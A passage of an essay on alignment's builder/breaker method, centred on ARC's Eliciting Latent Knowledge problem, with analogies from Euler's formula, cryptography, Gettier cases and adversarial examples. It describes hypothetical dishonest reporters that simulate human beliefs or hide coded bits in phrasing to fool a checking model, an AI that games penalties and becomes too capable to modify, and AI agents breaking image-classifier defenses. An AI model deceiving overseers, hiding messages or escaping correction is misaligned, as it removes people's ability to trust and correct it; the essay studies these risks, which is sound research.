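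For VP ≠ VNP, this means comparing one mathematical statement with another. A proof about an AI system also has to match a physical machine. For example, the proof might assume that the computer calculates exactly, so that (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 1. In the 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that many computers use, the answer is 0, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1. Researchers can fix this by proving a theorem about the arithmetic the computer uses.

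Defining what the system is supposed to protect is much harder. Suppose someone proves that the SmartVault will carry out a plan only if a judge program approves it, and the judge approves any plan whose predicted video shows a diamond. Even if the proof is flawless, a thief could still walk out with the diamond while the camera showed a picture of it.

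## Whether added constraints leave fewer failure stories

A builder who loses a round usually keeps the proposal and adds something to it, such as a penalty for the bad behavior or a second AI that checks the first. If every addition removes some failure stories and creates no new ones, builders have some reason to hope that the stories will eventually run out. Whether that hope is justified depends on what the builder adds.

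### What a restriction guarantees

Suppose training under a proposal could produce any system in a set S. A failure story describes how one of these systems does harm. Now suppose the builder revises the proposal so that training can produce only systems in a smaller set S′ within S, and changes nothing else. Any story against the revised proposal is about a system in S′, which is also in S, so the breaker could have told the same story before the revision. The stories against the revised proposal are therefore a subset of those against the original.

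In the four-sensor example, each additional sensor reading the developers checked was a restriction of this kind, because it eliminated functions without adding any.

A restriction can still leave infinitely many stories, and removing stories one at a time never exhausts an infinite supply. But several restrictions together can leave none. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers, infinitely many primes and infinitely many numbers above 2, but no number is all three. Likewise, a breaker's story may contradict itself if it has to get around several restrictions at once.

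Having fewer failure stories doesn't always make failure less likely. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 systems, and 10 of them are dangerous. A constraint excludes 5 of the dangerous systems and 85 of the safe ones. That halves the number of dangerous systems, but they now make up 5 of the remaining 10, so the chance of getting one rises from 10% to 50%.

Under Christiano's condition for success, a proposal also fails if it is uncompetitive. A restriction can make a system slower or less useful, so it may create a new failure story of this kind even when no new story of misbehavior is possible.

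### When a revision adds stories

The guarantee holds only if the builder changes nothing else, but many repairs add a component. One ELK proposal gave the SmartVault's predictor a helper, a second AI that reasons with human concepts. The predictor would describe the situation to the helper in human terms, let the helper work out what happens next, and translate the result back. The builder hoped that honest descriptions would save the predictor the most work, because a predictor that described only what a person would believe would first have to do the helper's work itself.

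According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the predictor might do better by describing an invented room. The description could include a computer in the corner running a calculation the predictor needs, and could state that the output strongly affects what happens next. The helper would then carry out the calculation, reducing the predictor's own work, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real vault. This failure story could not apply to the original proposal, which had no helper.

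A penalty can add failure stories even when the proposal gains no new component. Training minimizes the total of errors and penalties. Suppose the direct translator makes no errors and has a penalty of 5, the human simulator makes no errors and has a penalty of 8, and a third reporter makes one error, which adds 1 point, and has a penalty of 1. Training would produce one of the first two without the penalties, but with them it produces the third, which has a total of only 2. The breaker can then ask what the third reporter does when nobody can check its answers.

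A reader of the essay *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* contributed a real case from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged front-line ships. The organizers thought this too powerful and made swapping slower from 1982 on. Lenat wrote that the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile.

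### Five penalties and what they cost the breaker

The ELK report tried a series of penalties meant to make training prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. The breaker found an answer to each, but had to assume something more about the world every time:

| What the builder penalizes | Why this should favor the direct translator | What the breaker then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It doesn't need to contain a whole model of how people reason | The predictor is so large that translating its concepts is more complex than modeling a person |
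| Computation time | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Predicting what a person would conclude is easy on every training question |
| Reliance on results the predictor computes late | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | The predictor can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | The predictor has a short description, so a bad reporter can cheaply check for it and talk nonsense to any other |
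| Inconsistency between answers about different situations | True answers fit together without extra effort | A bad reporter can cheaply find false answers that fit together |

The third assumption is the least obvious. A thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond forever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it may need much more computation to determine whether the thief takes it. A reporter that has to answer quickly can save time by answering as soon as either result is available.

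Christiano and colleagues thought the penalties would "narrow the set of situations" in which training prefers the human simulator, though they didn't solve the problem this way. The breaker's world now has to meet all the assumptions at once, and some of them are hard to satisfy together. For example, the predictor must be enormous yet have a short description. The breaker answered with physics, in which a vast number of atoms obey a few simple laws. Without an example like that, the builder might have been able to show that the assumptions contradict each other, just as no number above 2 can be both even and prime.

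The fifth penalty came closest to leaving the breaker without a failure story. The breaker had only general reasons to think that a bad reporter could easily keep its answers consistent, and Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight".

### The 2022 prize

ARC then held a contest that paid other people to play the builder. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. By the time the contest ended in February 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

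The organizers could sort about 90% of the submissions into a few families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. Most of the submissions used approaches they had already considered, and they said they had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. So 197 proposals covered much less ground than the number suggests. The convergence also shows how economical a breaker can be, since a single counterexample often dealt with a whole family. (Whether repetition of this kind tells us anything about counterexamples nobody has found is a statistical question.)

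The family with the most winners grew out of a simpler idea, that the builder might reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is missing in one of them, a human simulator gives the same answers about both, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter can get the reward without being any more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and picking a story at random from those that fit the video.

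The builder then rewarded answers for being useful as well as varied. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal state. The better it does, the more reward the reporter gets. Random answers would help very little if the second AI has limited computing power, because it couldn't work backward from them to the state that produced them.

The breaker replied that the reporter could hide messages in its answers. "The diamond is still there" and "It's still there, the diamond" mean the same thing, so each choice between two such phrasings can carry one bit of information. The reporter could also use questions whose answers people don't know. If the true answer to a certain kind of question is "no" 90% of the time, a truthful answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, but a "yes" or "no" chosen by a private code can carry a full bit. The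 second AI would then perform well even though people reading the answers learn nothing true.

To prevent this, entrants proposed stripping out the wording or allowing only a few possible answers, so that the phrasing carries no information. They also required the answers to be consistent, which stops the reporter from making up each one separately. A reporter with a code now has to find a whole false world that fits both the video and the message, which could take a lot of computation.

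The breaker needs a world in which it doesn't. Perhaps the video leaves open many facts that hardly affect each other, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can then give any answer about each of them without contradicting anything. The builder could exclude questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but when people suspect tampering, many relevant facts are open too. The reporter could choose even its answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera to suit its code.

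### Does a further assumption measure progress?

The organizers thought a reporter could nearly always hide information in its phrasing, so they gave only an honorable mention to proposals that failed for this reason. They gave prizes to proposals that prevented this, because the breaker could defeat those only by making a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" about the world, namely that facts the video leaves open make it easy to hide messages.

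This standard measures narrowing better than the number of stories does. Adding a second AI made stories about secret codes possible, so the builder might have more stories to answer than before. But if the remaining codes work only in worlds with many loose facts, the revised proposal fails in fewer of the hard worlds that defeated the original.

A proposal with an added constraint may also fail in some easier worlds where the original would have worked. Suppose translating the predictor's concepts is simple, so that ordinary training would have produced the direct translator. Adding a reward for sending information could push training toward a code instead. ARC asked whether a proposal survived in a world that combined all the known difficulties, but a proposal that survives there could still do damage elsewhere.

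The standard also depends on the best counterexample the judges thought of. If somebody later finds one that needs no extra assumption, the apparent narrowing disappears. The organizers admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

Nobody put a probability on the assumptions. If the breaker needs five, and each has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five hold with a probability of about 0.24%. If each has a 95% chance, the probability is about 77%, and the builder has gained very little by forcing the breaker to make them. The two cases count the same under Christiano's consistency standard, because additional assumptions matter there only if they eventually contradict each other or something people know.

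### Why detail helps the breaker

Christiano observed in 2021 that failure stories about an algorithm get easier to tell as the algorithm becomes more concrete. This seems to conflict with the narrowing reply, because a more concrete algorithm leaves fewer possibilities open.

The conflict goes away once we treat a vague proposal as a family of proposals. To defeat the whole family at once, the breaker needs a story that works against every member. Suppose a family has three versions. Stories 1, 2 and 3 defeat version A, stories 2, 3 and 4 defeat version B, and stories 3 and 5 defeat version C. Only story 3 defeats all three. If the builder commits to version A, the breaker can use three stories instead of one.

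If the builder then restricts what version A's training can produce, some of those three stories may disappear. Choosing a version and restricting it both look like adding detail, but choosing one gives the breaker more failure stories, while restricting it can remove some. The builder can run only one version, and even the best version here has two stories against it, so the vague proposal was never safer than the versions it covers.

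Demski thinks the kind of objection matters more than how easy it is to find. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a fussy technical objection to an informal plan is a good sign, because it suggests the breaker couldn't find anything more basic. Demski also acknowledges that the breaker may have a vague feeling that the whole plan is doomed but be able to point out only small flaws. Even if the feeling is wrong, those flaws are worth knowing about.

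### Patching a system that searches

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument against patches concerns AI systems that search for the best way to reach a goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the website Arbital, where he published explanations of alignment problems, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. After its developers make it more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The developers subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which it gives people heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine instead.

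The developers penalize giving people any psychoactive drug by force. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements for heroin. After the developers add a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to the garbage and everything seems fine. Later, once it is too capable for anyone to modify against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

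Substitutes keep appearing because plans similar to a forbidden one tend to serve the goal for the same reason. If heroin scores 100 points on the goal, cocaine 99 and jokes 10, a 100-point penalty on heroin puts cocaine first.

Yudkowsky's example doesn't refute the claim about subsets, because with a fixed set of options, every prohibition shortens the list of bad ones. But the list grows whenever the AI becomes more capable, even if the builder hasn't revised the proposal. Shortening the list also adds little safety when the system picks whatever scores highest, since a single bad option near the top is enough to cause a failure.

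The ELK contest had a similar case, in which training was the search process. Some entrants proposed rejecting any reporter whose inner workings would help another model predict human behavior, since a human simulator must contain a model of people. The organizers replied that a simulator's workings could be too scrambled to use for anything else. It would still simulate people, and it could still be simpler than the direct translator. The same scrambled simulator defeated a second group of proposals, which penalized reporters that were easy to adapt to other predictors.

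Arbital limits the argument to rich domains, where people can't be sure that they have described every relevant alternative. Tic-tac-toe isn't a rich domain, because if a player's program must avoid the center, someone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. The argument also assumes that developers can't state exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated to check exhaustively, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

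Sometimes one constraint can replace a series of narrower ones. In *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and each gets its own rule. "Don't break vases" would have covered all of them. The essay suggests giving the robot several narrow rules as examples and having it infer the general one. A commenter noted that this works well when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. When people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits may be "get the button pressed" instead of the rule they intended.

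The broadest constraint would be "make people happy, but not in any way that has low value". Arbital accepts that this instruction would exclude every bad plan if the AI already fully understood what people value, but giving it that understanding is most of the original problem. Cutting off a computer's network connection is a more useful broad constraint because developers can state and check it without first solving anything else.

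Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. If the SmartVault could only lock a door, unlock it or sound an alarm, a person could examine each action. But they would also have to consider combinations, and three actions make about 3.5 billion sequences of length 20. Limiting the AI to plans that people can examine also gives up much of what made the SmartVault worth building, and the builder may lose for that reason.

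Christiano commented under the entry that he basically agreed. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something and uses improvised penalties to exclude a few bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed", and he would avoid the design altogether. The reply was that his preferred alternative, an AI that chooses actions people would approve of, would probably contain the same kind of search once somebody worked out the details. If so, his alternative is also an example of a proposal that looks safer while it is vague.

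### Turner's objection

Builders' own choices can narrow too. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected to abandoning promising approaches in a comment under Demski's essay. Turner mainly complained that a builder who gives way to one speculative danger after another ends up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", out of touch with the real problem.

Turner's example was the network that is rewarded for approaching diamonds and might come to care about the reward process instead. Turner often saw people conclude from stories like this that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) obviously won't work, and wanted them to ask which training settings would make the danger real. The simple approach might be the best place to solve the problem, and a builder who has already moved on to an elaborate scheme won't find that out.

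Suppose the simple approach has a 2% chance of failing from the danger the breaker described. The elaborate replacement avoids that danger but has a 20% chance of failing for reasons nobody has examined yet. By switching to it, the builder answers the breaker's story but makes failure more likely.

Demski replied that the game is closer to a search through many possibilities. An objection lowers the estimate for one region, and the players can return to it if the others look worse. The builder can also answer the breaker, as Turner did with the argument about the diamond network. Demski asked whether the real trouble was a habit of treating every counterexample as decisive, and why the game itself should encourage this. Turner largely accepted the distinction and said the criticism was aimed at how Turner had seen people play the game.

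I think Demski is right about the version of the game that uses probabilities, where the builder can weigh a 2% danger as a 2% danger. The defense works less well for the worst-case version, where even a 2% danger defeats the proposal, so the players have no reason to revisit a failure story unless they find a contradiction. Christiano does reexamine the old stories when every algorithm looks doomed, and he may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. But he does this after running out of new ideas, and by then a builder may have spent a long time in the corner Turner describes.

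The two also disagreed about how much a breaker's favorite failure story proves. Turner pointed out that under any training objective, part of the network might model the training process and aim for a good score. If that possibility were enough to reject an objective, every objective would be rejected. Demski was willing to look elsewhere for the answer, either in training that examines a network's insides or in a well-founded reason to think that training favors networks that don't model the training process. Demski said that a measure of simplicity known to filter out the networks that do model it would basically solve the problem of hidden goals, but that nobody had made the argument work.

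### What followed the hopes of 2021

The ELK report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year that would change the picture at 25%. The report says the hard part was originally expected to be finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. After the penalties had been worked through, it was no longer clear that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a collection of technical ones.

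ARC got new tricks and some new counterexamples from the contest, but no proposal it couldn't break. The narrowing was real, but it hadn't led to a solution by the time ARC moved on to other methods.

Researchers have made more progress toward understanding why the problem is hard. ARC wrote in the contest rules that it suspected better data would never be enough, and that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box" and reward a model partly for its structure. In June 2026, three and a half years after the report's target date, Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this suspicion. Their impossibility theorem gives the breaker a covering argument against a class of training methods.

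## Four long contests between proposals and counterexamples

Researchers have been telling failure stories about alignment proposals for only a few years, too short a time to see whether the stories run out. Similar contests in other fields have lasted longer. In each, someone made a general claim, critics found counterexamples, and defenders repaired the claim. Critics stopped finding counterexamples in some of these contests but were still finding them decades later in others.

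### Euler's formula for polyhedra

A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that vertices minus edges plus faces (V − E + F) also came to 2 for the other polyhedra he tried, including prisms and pyramids. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) retold the argument that followed as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, where the pupils take the positions of real mathematicians.

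The teacher begins with a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy devised in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so the task is now to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. V − E + F again stays the same.
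4. A single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The proof seems to cover infinitely many polyhedra at once, and many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought it had proved the formula conclusively. But in a friend's mineral collection, Simon Lhuilier had seen crystals with other crystals inside them. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2.

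In the classroom, a pupil called Delta rejects this counterexample, arguing that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Another pupil, Alpha, then joins two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular bases) along one edge. They form a single surface with 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta replies that exactly two faces must meet at every edge of a polyhedron, whereas four meet at the shared edge. Alpha offers a square picture frame, which meets every condition so far and gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Delta adds another condition to exclude it.

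Lakatos called this method monster-barring. Alpha sarcastically suggests ending the dispute by defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample could then exist, but nobody would learn anything about solids from the formula. A builder who answers every failure story by saying that the system in it "wasn't trained properly" makes the same mistake, because the answer doesn't help developers train one properly.

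Other mathematicians accepted the counterexamples and listed them as exceptions. Lhuilier listed three kinds: cavities, tunnels and faces with a hole in them. These seemed to his editor, Joseph Gergonne, to be the only possible exceptions. Twenty years later Friedrich Hessel found the joined tetrahedra, which weren't on the list.

The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that fails for a given counterexample and make that step a condition of the theorem. The picture frame won't stretch flat with a face removed, so the teacher restricts the formula to "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that will. This also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra.

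Alpha then puts a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face. The result is a simple polyhedron, but V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It has eleven faces because the small cube's bottom face has disappeared. The face the small cube stands on has become a square ring, and step 2 fails there because a line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two, so the line adds an edge without adding a face. Lakatos's teacher therefore adds a second condition and restates the theorem as V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all "simply-connected", meaning that any diagonal cuts the face into two pieces.

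A more cautious pupil, Beta, had proposed restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. That version is also true, but it leaves out many dented solids that obey the formula, and it doesn't explain why the exceptions violate it.

A pupil called Kappa thinks the contest can't end, because a critic can always stretch the meaning of a word. If "stretching" rubber may include splitting one edge into two, then the joined tetrahedra are simple after all, and they refute the new theorem. Kappa even offers a counterexample to 2 + 2 = 4, in which two articles that weigh two pounds each are delivered in a one-pound box and weigh five pounds in total.

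Such disagreements can be hard to settle. Johannes Kepler had described a spiky solid he called the urchin. If its faces are 12 five-pointed stars, it has 12 vertices and 30 edges, and V − E + F = −6. If they are the 60 small triangles that form the spikes, it has 32 vertices and 90 edges, and V − E + F = 2. The same object either refutes the formula or confirms it, depending on what counts as a face.

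But once people have agreed on what the words in a claim mean, a critic who uses them differently is attacking another claim. In the book edition, *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos, 2015), a pupil called Epsilon translates the theorem into vector algebra and fixes the meaning of every term, so nobody can stretch the words in the proof.

The conditions also turned out to describe an important class of polyhedra. The blog post *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) notes that the formula picks out the polyhedra that are topologically equivalent to a sphere, meaning that they can be bent and stretched into one. Mathematicians later extended the formula to surfaces with n tunnels, for which V − E + F = 2 − 2n if the faces are simply-connected. The picture frame, once a counterexample, has one tunnel, and the extended formula correctly gives 0 for it.

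### Encryption

The textbook chapter *Cryptography* opens with Edgar Allan Poe's 1841 claim that "Human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve." Poe was in effect predicting that failure stories about ciphers would never run out.

One such story concerns public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can read it. If a given message always produces the same encrypted text, an eavesdropper who suspects the message is either "attack" or "retreat" can encrypt both words and see which one matches. Designers can prevent this by adding randomness, but the encrypted text might still reveal something else, such as whether a number in the message is even. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali compared encryption to a disguise, which should hide a person's height as well as their face.

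In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali replaced these separate stories with one definition, now called semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted version, they could also efficiently work out without the encrypted version. "Efficiently" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

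They also described a scheme that meets the definition if a certain mathematical problem is hard. The scheme uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes. In a toy example, N is 77, or 7 × 11, and all calculations use remainders after division by 77. A real N has hundreds of digits.

To send a 0, the sender picks a random number, squares it and sends the remainder after dividing by 77. If the number is 10, its square is 100 and the sender transmits 23. To send a 1, the sender subtracts such a remainder from 77, for instance 77 − 23 = 54. No square leaves the remainder 54. The owner can see this because 54 leaves 5 when divided by 7, whereas squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. Someone who knows N but not the primes has no known fast way to tell the two kinds of number apart when N is large, and the assumption that none exists is called the quadratic residuosity assumption.

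Now suppose that somebody has a fast program that guesses the transmitted bit correctly 51% of the time, whichever bit it is. A reduction is an argument that turns a method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. In this case, it turns the program into a fast test for squares:

1. Take a number x that is one of the two kinds, without knowing which.
2. Multiply x by the square of a random number and keep the remainder. If x is a square, the result is a random square. If x is the other kind, so is the result. Either way, it is exactly like a transmitted bit.
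3. Run the program on the result and note its guess.
4. Repeat this with 100,000 random numbers and take the majority answer.

The majority will be wrong less than once in a hundred million tests. Any such program would provide a fast test for squares, whether it used statistics, a neural network or a method nobody has thought of yet. So if there is no fast test, there is no such program either. This makes the reduction a covering argument against every efficient eavesdropper.

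The reduction also works for longer messages. A 100-bit message can be turned into any other by changing at most 100 bits, one at a time. If a program gives a certain answer 10 percentage points more often for the final message than for the original, at least one of the changes must account for 0.1 points or more. The program can therefore detect that single-bit change, so the reduction applies to it.

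The original scheme is too wasteful for most uses because it turns every bit into a number as long as N. If N is 2,048 bits, a message becomes about 2,048 times longer. In Christiano's game, this builder would lose for being uncompetitive. But Blum and Goldwasser soon offered a better scheme in *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*. Its security rested on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and its speed and message length compared well with those of RSA, a standard scheme that lacked this guarantee.

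Cryptographers also had to decide whether they had chosen the right definition of security. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) compared three very different definitions, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao. They turned out to be equivalent, which is some evidence that they capture a real concept and not just one researcher's choice of words. Nobody has shown anything similar for "plausible failure story".

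A breaker can still attack the assumption. Nobody has proved that testing for squares is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The assumption would fail if anyone built a large quantum computer, because Peter Shor discovered a fast quantum method of factoring in 1994.

The security of SIKE, a scheme intended to resist quantum computers, depended on the difficulty of a problem about maps between elliptic curves that cryptographers had studied since 2011. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology kept SIKE as a candidate for a future standard. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a fast solution to the problem, based partly on a theorem from 1997. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one processor core. The attack did not rely on a mistake in the reasoning that connected the scheme to the problem,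 since the problem itself was easy.

Other failure stories lie outside the mathematical model. Semantic security assumes that the eavesdropper sees only the encrypted message. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to do its calculations can reveal its secret key. Such leaks are called side channels, and a scheme can have one even if its proof is correct and its assumption is true. Blum and Goldwasser's guarantee also covered only passive eavesdroppers. Cryptographers needed a stronger definition and new schemes to protect against attackers who send altered messages and watch how the recipient reacts.

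### The definition of knowledge

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases in which a person has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all specialists agreed that Gettier had refuted the definition, and they have tried many times to repair or replace it.

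In one of these cases, Smith shows a friend a new Ford and its bill of sale. The friend concludes that Smith owns a Ford, and infers that either Smith owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The friend has no idea where Brown is, but the inference is valid because an "either-or" statement is true if one half of it is. Smith is lying about the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The friend's conclusion is justified but true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

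One popular repair in the 1960s and 1970s added the condition that a person knows something only if there is no other evidence that would undermine the belief if the person learned of it. This deals with the Ford case, because the friend would give up the belief on learning that Smith was lying.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski answered with a medical example in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994). Dr. Jones diagnoses a patient with virus X because the patient has every symptom of it and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against it. No other known virus fits the symptoms, and Jones has no access to significant evidence against the diagnosis. But the symptoms come from an unknown virus and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, so the diagnosis is false, though justified.

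Zagzebski then changes one detail so that the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to cause symptoms or affect the antibodies. The diagnosis is now true, but Jones still doesn't know that the patient has virus X, because the evidence has nothing to do with the new infection.

A defender of the repair could object that Jones would abandon the diagnosis on learning about the unknown virus, so the condition isn't met. Zagzebski answers that a condition this strict excludes every false belief, since some fact always counts against a falsehood. Justification would then guarantee truth, which few philosophers accept. Safety engineers face the same difficulty when they require an assurance case to be indefeasible.

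The virus example follows a general recipe:

1. Start with a belief that is justified but, through bad luck, false.
2. Add some good luck that makes the belief true without affecting its justification.
3. The belief now meets the definition, but the person has reached the truth only by luck and so doesn't have knowledge.

Zagzebski argued that this defeats any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some further ingredient, if a false belief can also have that ingredient. For example, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposed that the further ingredient is that a person's mental faculties are working properly in a suitable environment. Zagzebski responded with a case in which Mary looks into a dimly lit living room and sees her husband in his usual chair. Her eyes are working as well as they normally do, but the man is her husband's brother. Her husband is sitting on the other side of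 the room, where she can't see him, so her belief that he is in the living room is true.

Rohin Shah's template for failure stories also fits every proposal, but the recipe is much more useful to a critic because it produces a specific counterexample to each definition and shows which definitions might escape. Zagzebski gave three ways to avoid the counterexamples. Philosophers could require a justification that guarantees truth. They could make justification and truth almost independent, and accept lucky true beliefs as knowledge. Or they could add a condition that mentions luck.

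The Korean paper *게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* ("Gettier cases and Gettier-style epistemic luck", 2015) replies that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases. It attributes the recipe's failure to a misunderstanding of the kind of luck involved. If the recipe isn't sufficient, some of the cases it produces aren't Gettier cases, and a definition of knowledge could survive them.

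The recipe also faces a logical difficulty, because it needs both the possibility of a justified false belief and a way of making that belief true that leaves the extra ingredient in place. Suppose the extra ingredient is that *if* the belief is true, its truth isn't due to luck. A false belief meets this condition automatically, so the condition doesn't guarantee truth. But step 2 fails, because the belief stops meeting the condition as soon as luck makes it true.

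This difficulty helps less than it seems to, because it leads to Zagzebski's third way out, which requires philosophers to give an account of luck. If the account is vague, critics can look for cases where it gives the wrong answer. The objections haven't ended, but Zagzebski explained why a large class of repairs can't end them. The June 2026 impossibility theorem about ELK is a similar recipe for producing a dishonest agent wherever an evaluator's beliefs match the truth in training but can differ from it afterwards.

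### Image classifiers

A program that recognizes pictures may correctly identify a cat, then fail when somebody changes the picture in ways too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. For more than a decade, researchers have been publishing defenses against them, and other researchers have been breaking those defenses.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes three well-known evaluations. In the first, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten detection methods they examined. The second, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), covered nine defenses that a major machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them appeared strong mainly because they hid the information that standard tests relied on, and the evaluators got past all seven at least partly. In the third,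 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more, even though the designers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defenses.

That makes 30 of 32 defenses. The evaluators chose which ones to examine, so this isn't an estimate of how often defenses fail. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) also concluded that researchers quickly refute most papers proposing a defense.

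These defenses failed even though their claims were fairly exact. Researchers usually state a threat model, which limits what an attacker may do, such as how far each color value in a picture may change. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a strong defense has to withstand future attacks within those limits as well as existing ones. It must therefore withstand every permitted change to a picture, but the designers had tested only some of them.

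Tramèr and colleagues thought that attacks of this kind couldn't be automated. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave the task to AI agents. One agent broke 13% of the published defenses in the benchmark, and a stronger model broke 21%. AI systems have become much more capable since those results in March 2025, so designers should now expect faster and cheaper attacks.

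A certified defense replaces a record of failed attacks with a covering argument. Suppose a network gives each picture a score and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Its designers have proved that changing a picture by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d. If a picture has a score of 0.6 and K is 2, then any change smaller than 0.3 moves the score by less than 0.6, so the score stays positive and the answer is still "cat".

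In general, the safe distance is the size of the score divided by K (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*). The argument covers infinitely many altered pictures, including those that future attackers will find by methods nobody has invented yet.

Proving a useful value of K for a large network is difficult. A network processes a picture in layers, and designers can get a limit for the whole network by multiplying the limits for its layers. If each of ten layers can double a difference, this method gives a K of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the safe distance falls from 0.3 to about 0.0006. The true limit might be much lower, but the designers haven't proved it. Hu and colleagues therefore use layers that never enlarge a difference, so K stays at 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters. Theirs have one to two billion, and the share of pictures with correct, certified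 answers on the large benchmark ImageNet improved by up to 8% at a distance of 1.

The other leading method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) calls these two approaches the best available for changes measured by ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

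A distance of 1 is small. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 color values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a change of size 1 evenly can alter each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Moving a detailed picture one pixel to the left is usually a far larger change by this measure, though a person would hardly see it.

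Attackers can therefore go outside the certified limits. A survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), mentions an attack on certified defenses that did this with changes that were large by the mathematical measure but still looked natural. The altered pictures received certificates for wrong answers. The certificates were mathematically correct, because they guaranteed only that small changes to the picture wouldn't change the answer, not that the answer was right.

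In May 2026 *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded that no defense was yet provable, strong in practice and usable on large systems all at once. Randomized smoothing typically guaranteed protection only against changes smaller than ones that people already can't see.

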